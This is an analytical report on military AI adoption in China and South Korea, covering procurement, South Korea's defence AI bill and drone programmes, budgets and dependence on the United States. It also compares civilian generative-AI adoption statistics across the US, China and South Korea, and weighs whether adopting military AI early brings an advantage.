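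The purges could slow AI purchases, because officials who have watched colleagues go to prison over contracts may hesitate to sign new ones. They could also make it easier for better suppliers to win contracts by removing corrupt buyers. Requests for DeepSeek kept appearing through 2025, so the continuing purges have not stopped small purchases. Large programmes are probably more vulnerable because they need generals to agree on budgets and share data between services.

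Centralized command gives the PLA reasons to adopt two different kinds of AI. PLA commanders share authority with political officers, and the Communist Party wants tight control over its troops. Software that gathers every unit's data on one screen suits the party because it lets a headquarters supervise more closely. But the headquarters would lose that control if the United States cut its communications. A 2021 study by CSET suggested that the PLA might therefore put AI inside vehicles and weapons, where it could work partly or fully without a link. China's leaders hesitate to delegate decisions to officers, but this approach would require them to delegate some to machines.

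### How far the estimates diverge

The Pentagon's latest annual report on China, published in December 2025, emphasizes progress more than the Chinese journal articles do. Erickson (2026), in *Latest Pentagon Report*, describes its theme as "simultaneous disruption and progress", with the PLA still advancing towards its 2027 goal despite the purges. The Pentagon also judged that Beijing had been catching up in generative AI, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025).

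The Pentagon and Chinese officers both have reasons to slant their accounts of the PLA. The Pentagon asks Congress for money partly by citing the Chinese threat, while officers who want reform or research funds have reason to emphasize the PLA's problems. The journal articles predate DeepSeek, and the Pentagon's report covers events only up to the start of 2025, before most of the known DeepSeek tenders, so neither is a good guide to the PLA in December 2026. Purchasing notices from the later period record what the PLA ordered but don't show how well it worked.

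Estimates of spending are no more certain. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (2026) reports a Washington consultancy's finding that China now spends more than the United States on equipment. That could be true even though China's total military budget is much smaller, because the Pentagon spends heavily on pay and operations. For AI alone, public award notices add up to about $270 million a year, while an older CSET estimate exceeds $1.6 billion.

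## How South Korea's military adopts AI

South Korea publishes far more about its military AI than China does. In 2026, South Korea's defence ministry reorganised itself faster than it equipped its soldiers. It gained a senior official for AI, a planning bureau, a research centre and a drone agency. Border units already use AI to monitor camera footage, but most AI combat systems are due between 2027 and the 2030s, and the law meant to govern them was still unfinished in November.

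### Fewer soldiers, more missiles and a change of command

South Korea's armed forces lost about 113,000 people between 2019 and 2025. Yu Yong-weon, an opposition legislator and former military affairs reporter, expects that even 300,000 troops will be hard to maintain by 2040, according to 양, in *유용원·부승찬 의원, ‘국방인공지능법’ 제정안 공동대표발의…“여야 의원 33명, 초당적 공감대*. Birth figures only partly support this. If conscripts fill about 177,000 places in the early 2040s, a force of 300,000 would need about 123,000 officers and non-commissioned officers, probably fewer than it has now. But these career soldiers would have to come from the same small age groups, and the army already struggles to recruit them. Yu made the claim while promoting his own bill on defence AI.

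The government is trying several remedies. The then defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, announced in 경향신문's *안규백, 병역 의혹에 “탈영했다면 제가 한기호 의원 아들* that from 2027 about 3,000 conscripts will be able to serve as technical non-commissioned officers instead of ordinary soldiers. This keeps trained people longer but doesn't enlarge the pool of recruits. In the Ministry of National Defense's *Preparing for the future battlefield through innovation and cooperation* (2025), Ahn had earlier described AI as "no longer optional but an essential element of military strength" and linked it directly to the fall in troop numbers.

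North Korea's missiles are the second cause. *South Korean Military-AI Integration* (Choi, 2026), by a researcher at the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, explains what AI is supposed to do in each part of the three-axis system. In Kill Chain, software would identify and follow missile launchers and handle several targets at once. In missile defence, it would predict an incoming missile's path, choose an interceptor and filter out false alarms. In retaliation, it would propose targets and assess the damage after each strike. The case for automation is strongest in missile defence, because a missile fired from near Pyongyang can reach Seoul within minutes. Automating Kill Chain is riskier, because North Korea might fire early if it expected to lose its missiles.

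The third cause is the OPCON transfer, the planned handover of wartime command over South Korean forces from the United States to South Korea. An American general has held that command since the Korean War, although South Korea took back peacetime control in 1994. In a war, the two countries' troops would fight under the Combined Forces Command, which an American general leads with a South Korean deputy. After the transfer, a South Korean general would lead it with an American deputy. The allies first planned the transfer for 2012, postponed it to 2015, and in 2014 replaced the date with conditions, including South Korea's ability to lead the combined force and to counter North Korea's missiles.

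Sources disagree about the current target for the OPCON transfer. Choi gives 2028, while Arthur (2026), in *South Korea supercharges defense budget to record levels*, gives 2029. The Korea Times' *Defense ministry seeks 8.2% budget increase for 2027 amid OPCON transition* places it before President Lee's term ends in 2030. In *Fully Committed to Building an Advanced, Strong Military Trusted by the People* (2026), the Ministry of National Defense commits to completing the transfer within the administration's term, which runs to June 2030. The earlier years are best read as hopes within that limit. A 2028 handover would also come before the upgraded command system that is supposed to support it, which is due in 2029.

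### Who is in charge of defence AI

Until 2026, nobody was in charge of AI adoption across South Korea's military. The defence ministry, the armed services, research institutes and the Defense Acquisition Program Administration, which buys weapons, each handled part of the work. Choi reports that critics repeatedly blamed this arrangement, along with a shortage of staff, for slow progress.

The National AI Strategy Committee, a presidential body that coordinates AI policy across ministries, started work in September 2025 and published an action plan on 15 December. The final text, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), is the government's AI plan for 2026 to 2028 and covers defence as one of 12 areas. The defence part has seven main tasks and 21 recommendations, including a data centre for defence AI, a chief AI officer for defence and a dedicated law. Choi sees the plan's core as a commitment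 to move defence AI from experiments to permanent use.

The defence ministry reorganised itself on 2 January 2026. A new assistant vice minister oversees four bureaus, which deal with AI planning, weapons policy, computer networks and logistics, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of National Defense Establishes Assistant Vice Minister to Oversee AI*. The AI planning bureau sets policy and supervises the collection and use of data. Choi calls the same post "Deputy Minister".

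This makes one person responsible for AI in the ministry, but that person cannot put a system into service alone. The Joint Chiefs of Staff still decide what drones the forces need, and the acquisition administration still signs the contracts, so a drone project has to satisfy at least two organisations outside the assistant vice minister's bureaus.

Companies also need military data, which security rules have mostly kept from them. In January 2026 the government announced "data safe zones" at five sites, closed research facilities where companies and institutes can work with military data after officials have removed identifying details. This should work well for maintenance records or medical files, but it may work less well for targeting, because the place and time of a sighting are often what a model needs to learn and also what would be most useful to an enemy.

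The ministry also plans five research centres, probably at the same sites. Kang Shin-chul, who had replaced Ahn as minister, opened the first on 12 October. The table follows Jhoo (2026), *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems*.

| Site | Work |
| --- | --- |
| Pangyo, south of Seoul (open) | Training robots to clear mines, dispose of bombs and detect dangerous chemicals |
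| Yongsan, central Seoul | Command and control, using classified data |
| Daejeon | AI agents, with the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology |
| Busan | Maritime logistics |
| Yangjae, southern Seoul | Automatic target recognition for the air force |

Only Pangyo, which the ministry runs with Ajou University, had opened by then. Its work on mine-clearing robots is a sensible place to begin, because clearing mines endangers soldiers and a robot that fails at it does less harm than a targeting program that selects the wrong truck.

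### The exemption and the missing law

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It excludes AI developed and used only for defence or national security if a presidential decree specifies it, according to ZDNet Korea's *유용원·부승찬 의원 '국방인공지능법' 대표발의…미래 전장 핵심 'AI 기술 우위' 확보*. The Act would exempt targeting software built for the army if the decree lists it, but would presumably still cover a commercial chatbot that officers use.

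Yu and Boo Seung-chan, a ruling-party legislator, wrote a bill to fill the gap and submitted it on 27 January with 31 other sponsors from both main parties, according to MLex's *Law to govern AI in defense sector proposed in South Korea* (2026). It would require the defence minister to write a plan every three years and chair a committee on defence AI. It would also set up a policy centre and a safety institute, and allow special buying procedures for urgent or innovative weapons. Its main safeguard is a duty to guarantee human intervention where automated decisions "could pose serious risks to human life or physical safety", as translated in The Korea Herald's *Bipartisan military AI bill proposed at National Assembly*.

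Civil-society critics consider that safeguard too weak. OhmyNews' *누구를 위한 '국방인공지능기본법'인가*, which the campaign group People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy also published, points out that the bill neither bans autonomous weapons nor explains how a person is supposed to intervene. It cites an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as targets, where a person approved each one, reportedly in about 20 seconds, and had little chance to notice a mistake. It also objects that the committee would consist only of people from the military and the arms industry.

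The sponsors reply that the bill is meant to set minimum principles without holding back research. They can also point to the safety institute and to a section on managing risks in systems that could seriously affect safety. These make the bill more than a subsidy for industry, but they leave unclear what counts as intervention, which is the critics' question. The American directive on autonomous weapons is also vague about how much human judgment is enough, but it requires senior officials to review most such weapons. A similar requirement would strengthen the Korean bill.

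The action plan called for the defence AI law to pass by the end of June 2026. In September the bill was still in the National Assembly's defence committee, according to *국방부, '소버린 AI'·국방AI법으로 신뢰 기반 구축 나선다* (오, 2026). On 7 October the defence ministry was aiming to have it passed by the end of the year, according to *국방부, '핵추진잠수함 특별법'·대미 협의 본격화…연내 국방인공지능법 제정* (이, 2026). On 6 November the National AI Strategy Committee was still calling for separate defence legislation, in a framework that otherwise favours amending existing laws over writing new ones, according to OhmyNews' *쏟아지는 AI 입법에... 정부, 일관된 '입법 틀' 마련*.

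A law to support makers of military chips moved much faster, since it is easier to agree on helping an industry than on when a machine may kill. The defence committee passed it on 14 April, according to the Ministry of National Defense's *Will Spare No Effort to Ensure Smooth Implementation of Legislation* (2026), and the cabinet approved it on 2 June.

### What soldiers use now and what is planned

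The South Korean military's clearest regular use of AI is on the border with North Korea and along the coast, where front-line units such as the 22nd Infantry Division, in the north-east, use software to analyse surveillance camera footage. The division has good reason to want help, because on 1 January 2022 a man climbed the fences in its sector and crossed into North Korea. The soldiers on duty failed to stop him, although cameras had filmed him and an alarm had sounded.

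Surveillance software can monitor an empty fence all night without the lapses in concentration a sentry might have, but it will sometimes mistake a deer for a person. If a sector has 300 cameras and each produces one false alarm a week, soldiers would have to check about 43 false alarms a day and might stop checking carefully. The system therefore reduces the number of soldiers needed only if false alarms are rare. Replacing sentries with it also makes a missed intruder more serious, because fewer people are nearby to notice.

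Most of the other programmes are at an earlier stage. The table's dates for company products are the firms' own targets, which Choi collected.

| Programme | What the AI would do | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Border and coastal surveillance | Spot people in camera footage | In use |
| Allied command system (AKJCCS) | Analyse the situation and suggest decisions | Operational by 2029 |
| "AI staff officer" | Assist commanders | Model by 2028 |
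| LIG Nex1 command software | Analyse reconnaissance and issue orders | 2027 |
| Hanwha guided weapon | Find targets in flight and launch attack drones at them | 2029 |
| KAI's AI pilot for KF-21 fighters | Detect targets and propose tactics | After 2030 |

The allied command system matters most for the OPCON transfer. South Korean and US forces have used the current version since 2015. In December 2025, Hanwha Systems won a 93.7 billion won (about $68 million) contract to upgrade it. The new version will collect battlefield data and give commanders AI analysis and suggested decisions. A South Korean general leading the combined force would rely on it much as American commanders rely on Maven.

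The AI staff officer is less clearly defined. In November 2025 the ministry described two kinds of assistant, "AI policy staff" to support the minister and "AI combat staff" to support commanders in battle. Choi's "AI staff officer" is probably the combat assistant, or an early version of it. The title could cover a program that drafts a supply plan or one that recommends which launcher to strike first, and the two would need very different testing.

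Hanwha's weapon would count as autonomous if it launched its drones without an operator's approval. If an operator had to approve each attack, the weapon would depend on a radio link that North Korea would try to jam.

The army also wants crewed and uncrewed units to fight together. Under a plan called Army Tiger Plus, drones and robots would enter minefields or difficult ground before troops do, and AI would track the enemy and predict when it would arrive. Outside combat, the Army Logistics Command wants robots to help with supply, maintenance, ammunition and medical work. In April 2026, it was still choosing an institute to study how to do this, and the study's tasks included defining the basic concepts, according to Hwang (2026), in *South Korean Army seeks to adopt AI, robotics in combat support*.

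Smaller projects may reach soldiers sooner. The ministry's "Defense AX Sprint" funds 20 projects that adapt civilian AI for military use, with 40 billion won by 2027, or about 2 billion won each. They include automatic weather forecasts, predictions of equipment failures and tools for searching public information. The best known would let a soldier use one secure phone to control drones from several manufacturers. *Launching Drones via Tactical Phones and Conducting Joint Operations with AI Interpretation* (Kim, 2026) reports that Samsung SDS leads this project and has supplied similar phones to the US Army since 2018. Each type of drone now needs its own controller, so the phone would be useful even if its AI were unremarkable.

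### Half a million drone operators

The ministry's "500,000 drone warriors" programme aims for every service member to be able to fly a drone, just as each can fire a rifle. Choi mistakenly lists this as a plan for 500,000 "war drones". *Korea launches joint drone headquarters* (Bahk, 2026) quotes a ministry official saying that the figure "represents the size of the military, not the number of drones". The figure is high even as a troop count, since the forces had shrunk to about 450,000 by 2025.

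The ministry planned to introduce about 11,000 training drones in 2026 and around 60,000, or roughly one per squad, by 2029. It also plans to buy more than 20,000 cheap expendable drones for reconnaissance and attack. That is a small stock by current standards. Ukraine produced well over a million drones in 2024, and a military using a million a year would go through 20,000 in about a week.

On 1 November 2026 the Defense Drone Agency replaced the Drone Operations Command, which had carried out strike missions with its own units. The army, air force and marines are taking over those units, and each service will handle both reconnaissance and attack. The new agency has 100 staff, compared with about 280 at the old command. It develops and tests drones, and tries to stop the services from ordering overlapping or incompatible models. Prosecutors accused former president Yoon Suk Yeol of having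 the old command's drones flown over Pyongyang in 2024 to create a pretext for martial law.

Spreading drones across the services follows the experience of Ukraine, which began with specialised drone units and gradually put drones into ordinary brigades and battalions, where crews could coordinate with artillery. The risk is that South Korea's services will buy different equipment for the same job, and a 100-person agency that doesn't control the purchasing budget may struggle to prevent this.

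An official told Bahk (2026), in *Korea swaps drone command for smaller agency focused on development, procurement*, that delays in fielding drones and AI were "a serious problem", and blamed the procedures required by procurement law. Under those procedures, the military fixes every performance requirement in advance, then contracts for a product that meets them. This suits tanks and ships, but drone technology can change within weeks. The ministry wants a law that would let units field equipment first and improve it as soldiers report problems. It also wants a list of certified commercial drones that units could buy quickly, modelled on the Pentagon's Blue UAS list. Such a list would speed up the first purchase, but it could cause new delays if each software update needs a new certificate.

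Shin Jong-woo, secretary-general of the Korea Defense and Security Forum, doubts that new procedures will be enough. He agrees that the services should run their own drones, but told Bahk that the military doesn't understand modern drone warfare and keeps fitting drones with expensive systems. As evidence, he cited an exercise where protective cages covered little more than the roofs of armoured vehicles. In Ukraine, he said, crews cover whole vehicles and still lose them.

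### What the budgets pay for

The ministry proposed a defence budget of 73.27 trillion won ($53.5 billion) for 2027, an increase of 8.2 per cent. President Lee's party has a majority in parliament, so approval is likely.

South Korea's 2027 plans include two separate items of 21.3 trillion won. One is the defence ministry's spending on capabilities for the OPCON transfer. The other, according to Hürriyet Daily News, is the government's spending on chips and AI, from data centres to robotics, most of which has no obvious military purpose.

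| Trillion won | 2026 | 2027 (proposed) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total defence budget | 67.7 | 73.27 |
| Capabilities for the OPCON transfer | 18.6 | 21.3 |
| KF-21 fighter | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Government-wide spending on AI and chips | about 11 | 21.3 |

Choi cites a lower defence total for 2026, 65.8 trillion won, the figure when the budget passed in December 2025. The government may have added the difference during the year. Arthur reports a 35 per cent rise in funding to prepare for the transfer, but the amounts in the table rise by about 15 per cent, so he is probably describing a narrower category.

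Most of the money for the transfer is for aircraft, radars and interceptors rather than AI, because South Korea has to get better at finding and stopping North Korean missiles. For instance, the ministry is speeding up a reconnaissance drone and a long-range air defence missile by about a year, so that both arrive between late 2027 and 2028.

Only a small share of South Korea's defence budget clearly goes to AI. For 2026 the defence ministry and the acquisition administration set aside 142.7 billion won (about $104 million) for AI in command, intelligence analysis, target identification and self-driving vehicles. That was four times as much as in 2025, but only 0.2 per cent of the defence budget. The figure omits much of the research budget and AI inside larger weapons programmes, such as the software in a fighter. A separate fund for future defence technology, which includes robots and drones,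 grew by about 40 per cent to 349.5 billion won. Drone spending is due to rise by almost 20 per cent in 2027. These fast increases from a low base are consistent with a military that is still paying mostly for prototypes.

### Dependence on the United States

South Korea could buy better AI than it can build, but its access would depend on American companies and on Washington. In June 2026, foreigners reportedly lost access to some of Anthropic's models briefly. A wartime headquarters can't wait for service to return the way an office using a chatbot to summarise documents can. The Pentagon had already faced a similar problem with Anthropic, despite having far more influence over an American company than Seoul does.

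The government's response is to develop its own model. Lee's budget includes 4.7 trillion won, about $3.4 billion, for frontier AI projects, and the ministry has adopted "sovereign AI" as a goal for military systems. The sum is around 33 times the ministry's dedicated AI spending in 2026, but little more than 1 per cent of private AI investment in the United States, so a South Korean model is unlikely to match the best American ones. It wouldn't need to match them for many military tasks. For summarising intelligence reports, a weaker model that reads Korean well, runs on the army's own computers and can't be switched off from abroad may be more useful than a stronger foreign model.

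It is also hard to say when a model is truly South Korea's own. In January 2026 the science ministry dropped the internet company Naver from its competition to build a national model, after criticism that its entry reused parts of Alibaba's Qwen. The remaining teams still train mostly on American processors, and Nvidia agreed in October 2025 to supply South Korea with more than 260,000 of them. The chip law of June 2026 supports research on chips for weapons, lets the military give priority to buying those chips, and reduces penalties for late delivery of weapons that use them (오, *'국방반도체법' 제정… '부품까지 직접 만드는 방산'으로 바뀐다*). The law could secure chips for missiles and drones, but it won't replace the processors in data centres.

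The OPCON transfer could expose another kind of dependence on the United States. A South Korean general would command American troops whose analysts use Maven, but his own staff might not have access to it. The 2027 budget funds a new wartime intelligence network for the Combined Forces Command, which should help the two sides share information. The United States would still decide which American intelligence could be used in South Korean models.

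Washington also affects the timetable for the transfer. In August 2026 President Trump called the allies' joint exercises "totally inappropriate and hostile" towards North Korea and ordered smaller ones. The allies use their large exercises to judge whether a South Korean-led headquarters is ready to take over, so smaller ones may provide less evidence that Seoul has met the conditions.

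## How fast AI is spreading through the three economies

South Korea's armed forces still pay mostly for AI prototypes, but its civilians are adopting the technology quickly. Microsoft estimates that 40.6 per cent of South Koreans aged 15 to 64 used generative AI (tools such as ChatGPT that write text or make images) between April and June 2026 (Nam 2026, *S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption*). Its estimate for the United States, which builds most of the leading models, was 33 per cent (Al Bayan, *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %*). Published figures for China range from 16 per cent to more than 50 per cent, so China could be far behind the other two countries or ahead of them.

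### Four ways to measure adoption

Researchers measure AI adoption by the number of people who have used it, the number of firms that use it, the share of work done with it, or the money that goes into it. Counts of people and firms give the largest numbers but don't distinguish light use from heavy use. Someone who asks a chatbot one question a month counts the same as someone who drafts every report with it.

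The US Census Bureau regularly asks employers whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Just over 21 per cent said yes in the second quarter of 2026, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper summarised by TechInformed, a technology news site. The rate is higher when large firms count for more than small ones, because large firms use AI more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 per cent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32 per cent when each firm is weighted by its number of employees.

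In August 2025 more than a third of American workers used generative AI at work, according to the Real-Time Population Survey, a regular online survey of adults. But its use accounted for only about 6 per cent of all working hours.

Spending is a better measure of where companies build AI than of where people use it. Much of the private investment in the United States pays for models and data centres that serve customers abroad. In China, investors put about 250 billion yuan (roughly $35 billion) into AI in the first half of 2026, 1.8 times the total for all of 2025, according to *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人！最新报告发布* (郑, 2026). Few of the products this money funds will have users yet.

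### Why the estimates disagree

Microsoft estimates AI use from anonymous records of what people open, mainly on Windows desktops and tablets, scaled up to cover phones and other devices. A single visit to any of 19 AI tools counts as use, and coverage is weak in parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) describes the measure as imperfect but the strongest available for comparing countries.

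Microsoft also sells AI and has a large stake in OpenAI, so it gains if governments compete to climb its rankings, but there is little sign that its method inflates the numbers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41 per cent of people in the Real-Time Population Survey used generative AI for work in November 2025. If that is a share of people with jobs, it comes to about 30 per cent of all working-age Americans, since roughly 72 per cent of them are employed. Microsoft's estimate for the second half of 2025 was lower, at 28.3 per cent, even though it was meant to include students and people who use AI only at home. Either the survey reached too many AI users, a common problem with online surveys, or Microsoft missed some.

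Estimates for China differ much more. Microsoft's figure for January to March 2026 was 16.4 per cent, according to Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?*. That is about 160 million people, and slightly below the world average of 17.8 per cent. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a state body, counted 602 million users in December 2025, or 42.8 per cent of the population, according to Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026). By mid-2026 CNNIC's count had passed 700 million. Its percentage would be even higher on Microsoft's base, which is people aged 15 to 64 rather than the whole population.

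Microsoft probably misses much of the AI use in China. Many Chinese people use AI mainly on their phones, and the 19 tools don't include ByteDance's chatbot Doubao. The analytics firm QuestMobile put Doubao's monthly users at about 170 million in late 2025, more than Microsoft's total for China.

CNNIC's figure may be too high. *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (王, 2026) describes it as an estimate, and Chinese state media did not report the question CNNIC asked. CNNIC also works for a government that has set targets for AI use. The true number is probably below CNNIC's figure but well above Microsoft's.

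| Country | Share using AI | What counts as use | Sample | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 33% | Any use of generative AI | People aged 15–64, Microsoft estimate | April–June 2026 |
| United States | about 41% | Generative AI for work | Adults, Real-Time Population Survey | November 2025 |
| United States | just over 21% | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | Employers outside farming, Census Bureau survey | April–June 2026 |
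| China | 16.4% | Any use of generative AI | People aged 15–64, Microsoft estimate | January–March 2026 |
| China | over 50% | Use of generative AI, exact question not reported | Whole population, CNNIC estimate | Mid-2026 |
| China | over 30% | Use of AI technology | Larger manufacturers, CNNIC report | June 2026 |
| South Korea | 40.6% | Any use of generative AI | People aged 15–64, Microsoft estimate | April–June 2026 |
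| South Korea | about 64% | Any use of generative AI | About 5,500 workers, Bank of Korea survey | May–June 2025 |

### How a new question doubled the US rate

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked American employers whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks whether they use it in "any of its business functions". The old wording was not meant to cover simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, a Bureau article reposted by Morris County EDC. A business that used AI only for such tasks could truthfully have answered no in October and yes in December.

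The rate rose from about 9 per cent at the end of June 2025 to about 18 per cent at the end of the year, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Some of that was real growth, but the survey question was also reworded. Allen reports that the rate under the old question rose by 68 per cent in the year to September 2025. At that pace, 9 per cent in June would have become about 12 per cent by December, so the new wording probably accounts for roughly six of the nine extra points. Poleg, whose website tracks the survey, plots the two questions as separate series for this reason.

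Differences in which firms are counted can also distort comparisons between countries. The Chinese adoption rate of over 30 per cent covers only manufacturers above a minimum size, while the Census Bureau's old American rate of 9 per cent covers every employer, including corner shops. The American rate weighted by employees, 32 per cent, is a closer match and shows no clear gap between the two countries.

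### What drives the pace in each country

China's State Council set targets for AI adoption in its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, which calls for AI in research, industry, consumer products, public services and government. The plan aims for uptake of "intelligent terminals and agents", such as AI phones and assistants, to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. It does not explain how officials should measure uptake.

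If the targets are shares of the whole population, China could meet the one for 2027. CNNIC's rate rose from 36.5 per cent in June 2025 to just over 50 per cent a year later, and at that pace it would reach about 70 per cent in another 18 months. Meeting the 2030 target would require many more people online, because only 80.1 per cent of the population used the internet at the end of 2025. The targets may therefore refer to something else, such as the share of devices or firms, which would let Beijing choose a measure that shows success.

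The boom began before the State Council published the targets in August 2025. DeepSeek released its free R1 model that January, and the number of users more than doubled in the first half of the year, from 249 million to 515 million, according to *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln*. AI Plus may matter more in factories, where local officials can subsidise equipment. Lim also said at the Korea Times roundtable that sluggish domestic demand holds back China's deployment of AI, and planning may not remove that limit.

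Microsoft's estimate of AI adoption in South Korea rose from 25.9 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 40.6 per cent a year later. According to The Decoder's *UAE leads with 64% AI adoption rate*, the company attributes the early part of this rise to government policy, models that handle Korean better, and an April 2025 craze for turning photos into cartoons in the style of Japan's Studio Ghibli.

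AI models' improved Korean is the most convincing explanation for the growth in South Korea. GPT-3.5 scored 16 points on the country's university entrance exam, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored a perfect 100. Use surged after GPT-5 was released in August 2025. The cartoon craze introduced many people to ChatGPT, but it came too early to directly explain the growth after June. Policy fits the timing less well, since the National AI Strategy Committee and the AI Basic Act both came after the rise had begun.

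Public investment will mostly come later. The government plans to spend only 2.6 per cent of its 2027 budget on AI and chips. In June it announced nearly $1.2 trillion of public and private investment in chip plants, robotics centres and very large data centres, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Samsung and SK hynix announced plans worth $3.5 trillion, about twice the country's yearly output, so they must expect to spend it over many years. These projects will add to the supply of chips and computing power but, at least at first, will do little to change how many South Koreans use AI.

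American adoption depends mainly on what companies choose to build and buy, and the federal government has no numerical target for civilian use. Microsoft's estimate of U.S. adoption rose by 4.7 points between the second half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, compared with 9.9 points in South Korea. Microsoft (2026) concluded that leading in models and infrastructure does not by itself bring wide use.

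American firms have become better at predicting their own use of AI. In late 2023 they expected the share using it to grow by more than 25 per cent in six months, but it grew by 14 per cent. At the end of 2025 just over 20 per cent expected to use it within six months, and just over 21 per cent did. Firms may now be basing their forecasts on definite plans rather than hopes.

### Whether civilian use strengthens the armed forces

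Kim argues that the AI race is now about turning AI into national power rather than inventing better models. This view is close to the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's theory that the spread of a technology matters more than its invention. Civilian adoption could strengthen armed forces through recruits, suppliers, data, factories and tax revenue, but the evidence is much stronger for some of these channels than for others.

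Civilian AI use reaches the armed forces most directly through recruits, especially in South Korea, where conscription brings in a cross-section of young men every year. In China, people under 40 made up 74.6 per cent of generative AI users in mid-2025. But civilian use prepares recruits for only some military jobs. Of China's users, 76 per cent ask AI questions and 32.5 per cent use it for work summaries, meeting notes or slides. This is useful practice for clerical work at a headquarters, but it doesn't teach people to spot wrong labels on satellite images. The AI boom also makes skilled people more expensive to hire. Chip engineers at Samsung and SK hynix have been demanding higher payouts, and a conscript army can't match those companies' salaries.

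There is much better evidence that militaries draw on commercial AI suppliers. Commercial models run on the Pentagon's classified networks, firms that appear to be private win almost half of the PLA's published AI contracts, and South Korea pays companies to adapt civilian AI for its forces. These suppliers, however, depend on a country's ability to build AI, not on how many of its citizens use it. A large home market gives firms revenue and feedback, but American firms sell worldwide. South Korea was already the second-largest market for paid ChatGPT subscriptions in 2025, so its subscribers help fund OpenAI, a Pentagon supplier.

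Civilian data probably helps with translation, maintenance and driverless vehicles. China reports more than 120,000 "high-quality datasets", but the number doesn't show what they contain, and office documents or shopping records won't help software recognise a submarine. The PLA lacks combat data, which civilians don't produce.

Factories matter most in a long war that uses up drones by the million. China has a large manufacturing advantage, and both Russia and Ukraine have relied on Chinese parts for their drones. AI's contribution to that advantage is harder to measure. CNNIC's report forecasts that Chinese firms will make more than 100,000 humanoid robots in 2026. The robots have no proven military use yet, but their motors, batteries and sensors are closer to what a drone maker needs, so an industry that makes these parts cheaply could be valuable even if no army ever uses the robots.

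Tax revenue can help any armed force, but governments don't have to spend it on defence. South Korea's chip boom has brought in record taxes, and for 2027 the government plans to put 162.3 trillion won, more than twice the proposed defence budget, into a "Future Fund" for long-term growth. The whole budget is due to grow by 12.8 per cent, faster than defence, so defence's share would fall from about 9.3 to 8.9 per cent. The boom also comes from selling memory chips to data centres worldwide, so it would continue even if South Koreans stopped using chatbots.

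In China, where military spending has stayed close to a fixed share of the economy, faster growth would raise military spending more automatically. If AI added half a percentage point to growth every year for ten years, the economy and the military budget would both end up about 5 per cent larger than otherwise. At the 2025 level, that would add roughly $17 billion a year to the military budget, which is less than the increase in 2025 alone.

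### Why the military can lag behind or lead

High civilian use may not spread to the armed forces, because security rules stop soldiers from bringing the tools with them. In South Korea, the tools civilians like best are also often foreign, so a government that doesn't want to depend on ChatGPT in wartime can't count its 40.6 per cent as military strength.

Civilian use of AI doesn't help a state get specialised systems such as Maven from an ally either. At the Korea Times roundtable, Kim Sung-han, a former national security adviser, suggested that South Korea should use its close integration with US forces to learn from American technology before it takes over wartime command. That learning happens in joint headquarters and exercises, and wide civilian use of chatbots would add little to it.

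Armed forces can also adopt AI ahead of the public. The United States ranked 21st in Microsoft's AI adoption table in early 2026, but all of its combatant commands use Maven, while South Korea, in 16th place, doesn't expect its command system until 2029. The United Arab Emirates ranks first, with 73.3 per cent in the second quarter, but few analysts would call it a leading military AI power. These few cases can't show whether public adoption strengthens military AI, and any effect may take years to appear. South Korea's conscripts of 2031 are about 15 now, and many of them will have used AI throughout secondary school.

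## Whether adopting military AI early brings an advantage

The United States put Maven into use years before South Korea expects to have its own AI-equipped command system, and Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum assumes that such leads win wars. History and the recent wars in Iran and Ukraine only partly support this belief in a first-mover advantage, a lasting benefit gained by adopting something before rivals do. Armies have gained from reorganising around a new technology before their rivals did, but seldom from just owning it first.

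### The case for moving first

An army that uses an AI system gains experience it can't buy. An analyst who rejects a wrong label gives engineers an example for training the next version and learns where the software tends to go wrong. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates about 80,000 a year later, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. A rival that started in 2027 could perhaps buy software just as good, but its staff would need years to gain the same experience.

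The data may be less valuable than it sounds. Thousands of pictures of Iranian missile launchers in open desert won't necessarily help software find Chinese launchers under trees. The staff's experience with the software probably carries over better from one enemy to the next.

Speed is the other benefit. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, has said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If that is right, halving the gathering time would nearly double what a team could analyse, and a tenfold gain would require cutting it by about 93 per cent. During the Iran war, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said that AI can turn work that took hours or days into seconds, while people still make the final decisions, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

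Al-Monitor (2026) quotes a speaker at a Palantir event who argued that cutting the kill chain from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete, so the West should get capabilities that the rest of the world lacks. Speed matters much more against a missile truck that hides again within half an hour than against a headquarters that will be in the same place tomorrow. In both cases the army also needs a weapon within range.

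### The case against

An early lead in military AI may not last, because rivals can copy the technology. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) pointed out that training an AI system takes a great deal of computing power, but running it takes far less. The trained system is software, which spreads more easily than ships or aircraft. Companies also spread commercial technology because they want to sell it. Horowitz compares this with the railways of the 19th century, which businesses built so widely that no country could keep a military lead in them.

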